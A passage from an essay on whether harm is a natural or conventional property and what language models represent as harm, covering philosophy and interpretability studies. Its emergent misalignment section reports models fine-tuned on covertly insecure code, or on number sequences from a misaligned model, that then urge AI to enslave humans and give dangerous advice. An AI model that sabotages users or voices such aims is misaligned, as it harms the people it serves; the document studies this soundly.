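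Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), argued that what is good for people is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed and rational. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. What is good for Lonnie depends on facts about his body and psychology, and he can be wrong about it. A system that only copied his choices would bring him milk, so Railton's theory supports the warning against imitation, although Railton rejects the idea that value lies outside the natural facts.

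In "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), Boyd compared goodness to a biological species. Members of a species share a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, though no single trait is essential. Boyd thought the things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, also form a cluster, because they support one another. "Good" refers to this cluster if the cluster has guided how people use the word.

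Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, which we can adapt to harm. Suppose that on a planet like ours, disrespect for rank guides how people use the word "harm", while pain has no influence on it. On Boyd's theory, their word refers to something different from ours. But if they said that beating a servant did him no harm, we would think they were wrong about harm, not that they were talking about something else. A value learner that accurately learned their use of the word would make the same mistake.

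In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson gives a more abstract argument that harm is a descriptive property. If two situations are alike in every descriptive respect, including people's feelings and conventions, one can't contain a harm that the other lacks. We could therefore describe every possible situation that contains a harm and join the descriptions with "or", and the resulting sentence would be true in exactly those situations. Critics answer that two different properties can always occur together, such as having three sides and having three angles. Even if Jackson is right, the list of descriptions would be endless, so nobody could learn it one item at a time.

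### Whether harms have anything in common

John McDowell, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), doubted that an outsider could see any pattern in such a list. Someone who didn't share or at least understand a community's concerns might see nothing in common among the things it calls cruel, and so couldn't predict what it would call cruel next. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of evaluative concepts. A broken leg, a slander the victim never hears and a missing tip may all be harms, but they share no obvious physical feature.

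Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn a word such as "harm" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. The three philosophers argued that people couldn't learn the word this way if harmful cases had nothing descriptive in common, so the cases must share some pattern, even if nobody can state it.

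This is a strong argument that the pattern exists, but the pattern may be complex, or depend on people. The only thing harms have in common might be that they matter to creatures with our bodies and concerns. That would still be a natural fact, but a learner might need something like human reactions to detect it. McDowell could accept this, since his claim was about what an outsider would see.

If a neural network learned from labelled descriptions of events and then classified unfamiliar ones correctly, its success would show that there is a pattern in how people describe harm. There might be no simpler pattern in the events themselves. The people who wrote the descriptions chose which details to mention and often used words such as "cruel" or "victim", so the network would have help from human judgments even if it had no human feelings itself.

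### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who defended Markov blankets against Demski's objection, has proposed a more ambitious answer. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will tend to arrive at some of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. His standard example is a gas. The exact positions of its particles soon become useless for prediction, but its energy, volume and number of particles remain useful to any observer.

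Wentworth looks for a hidden variable that meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Once we know the variable, the different parts of a system carry no further information about one another.
- We can work out the variable from any single part.

A serious burn nearly fits this description. The damaged tissue, the patient's screams and the doctor's notes are related because of the burn, and any one of them is good evidence of it. But a convention nearly fits it too. The custom of tipping explains why different New Yorkers tip alike, and a visitor could learn the custom from almost any of them. So even if the hypothesis is true, it suggests that a system could learn about both natural and conventional harms, and it doesn't separate the two.

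The main objection is that abstractions also involve choices by observers. Even in Wentworth's best case, physicists who calculate the entropy of a gas have to divide its possible states into groups, and the laws governing the particles don't determine how. Some of these choices matter little, such as making the smallest divisions finer, which only adds a constant to the classical entropy. The choice of which quantities to track matters more, and it depends partly on what someone wants to know.

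To identify harm, an observer also has to choose whose condition to track. Chemotherapy kills many cells and may save the patient. The cells and the patient are both real, and an observer could make good predictions about either. We describe the treatment in terms of the patient because we care about patients, and a system that merely predicted well would have no reason to do the same.

Agreement among AI systems is weak evidence that harm is independent of human convention. Different neural networks often represent things in similar ways, and this might be because their representations reflect the structure of the world. But the similarity could also arise because the networks learn mostly from text and photographs that people produced. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a developer who only wants a system to share the human concept of harm.

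### A claimed proof that nobody can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification of harm can be complete. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and *I* the information in a system's specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average number of bits needed to record whether a situation is harmful, and the mutual information *I*(*O*;*I*) is the number of those bits that the specification supplies. The theorem is that

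*I*(*O*;*I*) < *H*(*O*)

The proof has two steps:

1. *O* is external to the system, so it contains information that is not in *I*.
2. A complete specification would require *I*(*O*;*I*) = *H*(*O*), which would mean that *I* fully determines *O*.

Young concludes that a complete specification is impossible because these statements contradict each other, but the first statement already assumes that conclusion. By definition, *I*(*O*;*I*) equals *H*(*O*) minus the uncertainty about *O* that remains once we know *I*. Saying that *O* contains information that is not in *I* therefore just means that some uncertainty remains. *O* can be external without any uncertainty remaining. For example, a coin toss is external to a notebook, but if someone writes down the result correctly, the notebook contains the whole bit.

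Young also proposes to measure *H*(*O*) by how much people disagree about harm, but *O* is supposed to be the true answer, so the two quantities can differ. If 500 of 1,000 cases are harmful and everybody classifies every case correctly, *H*(*O*) is 1 bit even though nobody disagrees. A list of the answers would then completely specify harm for those cases.

A separate argument concerns the ambiguity of the word "harm". If half of all speakers use it to mean physical injury, a quarter distress and a quarter financial loss, the word has what Young calls a semantic entropy of 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no system can guarantee alignment with the truth if this number is above zero. But we can often remove an ambiguity by stating which sense we mean. In Young's main example, a medical triage AI must choose between treating five moderately injured patients and one severely injured patient.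 People may disagree about how it should compare the harms while agreeing that each patient is injured.

Young concedes that others could challenge the proof's assumptions, and the practical advice, to build systems that can cope with uncertainty about harm, doesn't depend on the proof. Young also plausibly suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. Customs do change, so a fixed list of harms would eventually become incomplete. A specification that referred to whatever the local custom is, as *c* does in the traffic example, could stay accurate for longer if the system could find out the custom.

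### Teaching morality first

Many attempts to give AI systems a sense of value concentrate on moral values, and "do no harm" is an obvious place to begin. Three doubtful assumptions would justify this focus: that moral values matter more than other values, that methods that work for them will also work for the rest, and that different kinds of value mostly interact by outweighing one another. A trivial moral consideration, such as a slight discourtesy, needn't outweigh a huge benefit to oneself. Methods that suit written descriptions of conduct may not suit music or humour, which people may have to experience to appreciate. And one value can strengthen or weaken another, as when a joke is less funny because it is cruel.

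Harm depends on other values more than most moral concepts do. A stripe on the *Mona Lisa* deprives visitors of something only if it spoils the painting, and whether a comforting lie harms someone depends partly on how much it matters to know the truth. A system that learned about harm only from examples of wrongdoing might also miss setbacks that wrong nobody, such as Feinberg's example of a frail man who falls when somebody sneezes.

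Teaching a system every kind of value at once would require far more labelled data than anyone has. A more practical approach would teach closely connected kinds together, starting with what is good for people and what they owe one another. Examples of burns and starvation could still come early, because a system can recognise them as harms without first learning about beauty or humour.

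## What language models and trained agents have been found to represent as harm

A language model turns each request into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and computes its answer from them. When a developer publishes a model, researchers can read its hidden states without relying on what the model writes. They can look for a learned value representation, an internal state that differs between harmful and harmless things. Most of the models in these studies are small by 2026 standards.

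### A direction for harmfulness

The usual method is to give a model many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract:

*v* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between the averages would be (2, 0), so the first number would show how close a new request was to the harmful group. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and researchers call the difference between the averages a direction. They compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

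Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so a direction found in this way might represent only refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. They read the hidden state at the last word of a request and again after the formatting that follows it. They then examined cases where the models made mistakes, such as refusing to help someone who asked for the easiest way to "sever" his employment. In these cases, the hidden states at the last word grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those after the formatting grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

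Zhao and colleagues also asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden state tended to change the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at no. On Llama 2 the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. These results are good evidence that these models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

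But "harmful" here means whatever the people who compiled the test requests labelled harmful. One of the datasets lists political campaigning as a risk category, apparently because AI companies have restricted it, although writing a campaign leaflet doesn't obviously set back anyone's interests. A direction learned from such labels could partly represent company policy.

The harmfulness directions also differed between categories. On Qwen 2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. This suggests that the model has several related representations of harm rather than one. Because the category combines harassment with violence, this result doesn't show whether the model distinguishes insults from physical attacks.

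### The same requests in other languages

A representation of harm that worked only in English would probably depend on English wording. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) derived a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of text online and tested it on 13 others, using Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models nevertheless refused only 43.9 per cent of harmful requests in the six languages with the least text, compared with 87.9 per cent in the original ten.

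Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, thought this kind of test was too easy, because a classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones by topic or style if the two groups are about completely different things. They therefore trained a classifier on Qwen 2.5's hidden states for English requests and tested it in nine other languages, first on an easy set and then on a set in which harmful and harmless requests had similar wording.

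| Language | Easy set | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. Poor translation can't fully explain them, because the Telugu and Arabic translations were about equally good. The models split Telugu words into far more pieces than French words, which may be part of the explanation. The results depend on the requests being labeled correctly, but the paper at one point describes its "harmful" requests as safe ones written to look unsafe. This is probably a slip, because XSTest, the collection they come from, contains both harmful requests and safe ones that look harmful.

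The classifier probably fails in Amharic because the model has learned from much less Amharic text than English text. Even if the results hold up, they don't show that harm varies with culture, since Amharic and English speakers agree that poisoning is harmful.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of culture. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them with local idioms and settings. Within each language, the literal and local versions shifted the hidden state in almost the same direction (similarities between 0.95 and 0.996). But in nearly every case the shift retained less than 10 per cent of the English signal. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27 per cent.

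Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation of harm in the languages they studied. However, they measured a direction for refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be largely separate from harmfulness. The rewriting also kept the harmful purpose of each request, so the comparison tests only the effect of local wording. A test of local conventions would have to include requests for acts that are harmful in Accra but not in London.

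### Emergent misalignment

Some striking evidence for a general representation of good and bad came from an accidental finding. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, when asked about things unrelated to code, the model sometimes claimed that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or offered dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and first reported it in 2025.

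Training on secure code did not have this effect. Nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. In that case the assistant was doing what the user wanted rather than sabotaging them. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention matters, not just the content of its answers. Consent made a similar difference in the example of the surgeon and the mugger.

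A natural explanation is that sabotage, cruelty and bad advice share an internal representation, so training that strengthens one strengthens the others. If so, the model has learned that very different bad things have something in common. The shared feature might be only that people disapprove of them, or that a villain in a story would do or say them, rather than that they are all harms.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to continue number sequences generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The trained models also gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions resembled the training data. The number 666 is sinister only because of a Christian tradition, and 911 only because Americans dial it in emergencies and associate it with the attacks of 11 September. The results might suggest that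 purely conventional associations can make a model behave badly in general.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment that took number sequences from a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 and removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, including 187, the section of the California penal code that covers murder. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, so the associations can't fully explain the effect and may not be needed for it.

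Later work has also weakened the case for a single representation. Researchers had reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different kinds of training developed very similar internal directions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
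| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, even though bad medical advice can kill someone and an unpopular taste only departs from what most people enjoy. The similarity disappeared when the researchers rewrote the same tastes as computer code. The format of the training data seems to have mattered more than whether it was dangerous.

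Li and colleagues also found that they could predict which questions misalignment would spread to. The further a question was from the training data in the original model's hidden states, the less evil the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data.

A direction can also reflect things other than misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) calculates a direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers, and warns that it may partly reflect the answers' content or style. Emergent misalignment suggests that models link many kinds of bad conduct, but it is weak evidence that harm is the link.

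### Raters and local etiquette

Many models learn from human ratings, and raters in different countries disagree about harm. In 2021 Jialun Jiang and colleagues published a survey of 1,696 internet users in eight countries about harmful content online. People in every country thought the worst content was far worse than the rest, but countries differed considerably over which content was more severe.

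In 2024, Aida Davani and colleagues at Google released D3CODE, a larger collection of ratings. More than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated over 4,500 sentences for offensiveness and answered questions about their moral values. The ratings varied substantially between regions. In a related analysis, the researchers found that differences in concern about care and purity helped explain the variation.

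These ratings measured offence, so they can't show whether the same people would disagree about physical danger. A better study would have them rate both a slur and a wrong dose of medicine. If they disagreed much more about the slur, that would support Baker's division between primitive and conventional harms.

NormAd, a test that Abhinav Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures whether models know local customs. It contains about 2,600 short stories based on etiquette in 75 countries, such as customs for visiting and giving presents. A model has to say whether someone's behaviour in the story is socially acceptable. When the question included the relevant rule, the best models got fewer than 82 per cent right, compared with more than 95 per cent for people. When it included only the country or a general value, the models scored below 60 per cent. They did better on English-speaking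 countries than on poorer ones in the global South.

These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. But if some harms depend on convention, a system has to find out the local custom and work out what it implies for a particular person, and the two versions of the test measure these two abilities. Even a perfect score on NormAd wouldn't show that a model could tell harm from bad manners, because every story is about manners.

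### Moral judgement and manners in the same model

Turiel's distinction offers a more direct test. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for it inside 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in only a word or two, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked the pairs, and 227 survived:

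- 80 moral pairs
- 107 pairs that differed by some other standard, such as etiquette, prudence or good reasoning
- 40 descriptive pairs in which nobody's conduct was at issue

The researchers then looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the other and measured how far the model's verdict moved. In each model, they had already identified ten heads that moved moral verdicts. These heads were about as important for the other standards. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on non-moral pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

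The same heads were active when something good or bad simply happened to a person. This resembles Feinberg's separation of setbacks from wrongs, since the models evaluate misfortune and misconduct with many of the same mechanisms.

The models use the same machinery for different standards but can usually tell them apart. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models gave the highest probability to the standard chosen by human checkers in 81 to 92 per cent of cases. Removing information about the standard had a small effect on moral verdicts, weakening the preference for the better phrase in a moral pair by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight models tested.

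Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, but Liga and colleagues varied the conduct and never the rule. A model could therefore correctly label rudeness as a matter of etiquette and still classify it as wrong in a country where nobody minded.

### Training on the opposite rules

A harder version of the test would try to teach a system that hitting people is fine. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) proposes training a system first on ordinary norms and then on the same norms reversed. After the second round, the system should change its judgements about conventions, because a convention is whatever the community now follows, but keep its judgements about moral matters. If it learned in the first round not to hit people with a bat and approves of it after the second, its earlier judgement was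 right only because its original training data happened to be right.

GPT-4o did badly by this standard, because training it on faulty code that didn't mention slavery changed its answers about enslaving humanity.

Olson proposes giving a system a few moral axioms that training can't override, such as a prohibition on harming others. The system would still record that a population approves of something cruel, but would not judge the act acceptable itself. Olson and Kenneth Forbus tested this in 2023 with a program that learned norms from statements and combined them with moral axioms and rules for reasoning about what is forbidden or permitted. After training on opposing statements, the program still judged moral situations correctly and could learn conventions.

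The experiment shows that a system can keep some norms fixed while learning others. Its designers had already decided which norms are moral, so the result doesn't show that the program discovered this. Olson raises a similar objection, that the system may be obeying its programmers much as a believer obeys God, and replies that very abstract axioms depend less on one society's outlook.

But a more abstract axiom takes more work to apply. A system can't tell from a ban on harming people whether leaving no tip harms a waiter. Olson accepts that deciding what counts as harming someone takes a great deal of experience of the world. If some of that experience is learning customs, bad data could corrupt the system's idea of harm without changing the axiom. For example, a system that learned that beating apprentices doesn't harm them could permit the beatings and still obey the ban.

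### The taboo on a harmless berry

Conventions can also help agents to avoid natural harms. In 2022 Raphael Köster and colleagues published a simulation in which artificial agents learned by trial and error to gather berries. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects came after a delay, so the agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. The researchers compared three worlds:

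1. No berry was taboo.
2. The poisonous berry was taboo. Eating it marked an agent, and the others earned a reward for punishing marked agents.
3. The poisonous berry and a harmless one were both taboo.

The agents learned to avoid the poison better in the second world than in the first, because punishment came sooner than illness. They did better still in the third, where the pointless taboo gave them more chances to practise punishing offenders, so the useful taboo became effective sooner.

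Here we know which harm is natural because the researchers programmed it. If everyone stopped punishing, the poisonous berry would still make agents ill and the other would have no effect. Yet an experienced agent in the third simulated world may avoid both, and an observer couldn't tell from its choices alone which one was poisonous. The agent may not represent the difference either, since it could have learned to avoid both berries because of the punishment.

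The simulation shows that a harmless rule can be useful to a society that also has an important one, which makes it harder to separate harm from custom by asking which rules are beneficial. It doesn't show that human taboos arose this way, because the researchers decided which berries were taboo and rewarded the agents for punishing. The agents only had to learn to enforce and follow the rules.

### Learning what is appropriate

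Joel Leibo, who worked on the berry simulation, and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued that AI systems should learn what is *appropriate* in each community. Under their 2024 theory, people usually decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, and communities teach the answers through approval and punishment. In a 2025 paper, Leibo and others rejected the assumption that people would agree on one morality if they reasoned well enough. They compared society to a patchwork quilt and suggested that AI systems should help people live together despite lasting disagreement.

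Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, make a similar argument about the lists of harms that AI developers use. They think each community should rework these lists in its own terms, and they use education as an example. A school may confiscate a pupil's phone, which would be an intrusion elsewhere, and teachers may watch pupils more closely than adults would tolerate. But pupils also need to be able to make mistakes without having them exposed more widely. A chatbot that shared a child's wrong answers could therefore do damage that a general list of privacy harms might miss.

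This is sensible advice about privacy, but Kennedy and Vargas Campos go further and say that the harms of AI systems are socially and culturally constructed. Their examples don't support such a general claim. If a chatbot gives a pupil the wrong dose for her asthma medicine, that dose affects her lungs the same way whatever her school's norms are.

Leibo's proposal has a similar difficulty with communities that approve of cruelty. A system that learned only what was appropriate in a workshop where masters beat their apprentices would accept the beatings. Leibo and colleagues can answer that the workshop is also part of a town and a country, whose laws may forbid the beatings. They want several authorities to share control over AI systems for this sort of reason. That helps if some wider community objects, but it would not have helped people enslaved in societies where the workshop, the town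 and the law all accepted slavery.

Whose view within a community the system should learn may also be unclear. The apprentices probably have a lower opinion of the custom than the masters do, and the masters may have written most of the records. The proposal still works well for conventional harms such as insults, because a system must know what people there find offensive to avoid offending them, but it is weak when applied to pain.

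### What models may have copied

If future studies found the same harmfulness direction in every model and every language, this could reflect the structure of the world, as Wentworth's hypothesis suggests, or only the human writing that the models share. In the second case, the models' agreement would add little to the evidence from that writing, just as ten newspapers that print the same agency report add little to the report itself.

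*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that fits both explanations. Some researchers have read moral categories from the middle layers of models, which suggests that models can form them without special moral training. Others have found that models adjust their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A model might do this if it had learned how different groups talk about morality, whether or not it had also learned what hurts people.

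Köster's agents learned without human text, so they couldn't have copied human opinions about poison. But they avoided poison only because the researchers had made illness or punishment reduce their rewards. The researchers assumed that some outcomes are bad for the agents, so the simulation can't provide independent evidence that they are.

A better test would use a harm that people had not yet recognised. Researchers could train a model only on text from before doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer, and see whether it represented smoking as more like poison or chewing gum. If it reproduced the opinions of the time, it would probably treat smoking as harmless for most people. If it represented smoking as dangerous because of scattered reports of coughs and early deaths, it would have learned something about harm that most of the writers didn't know.
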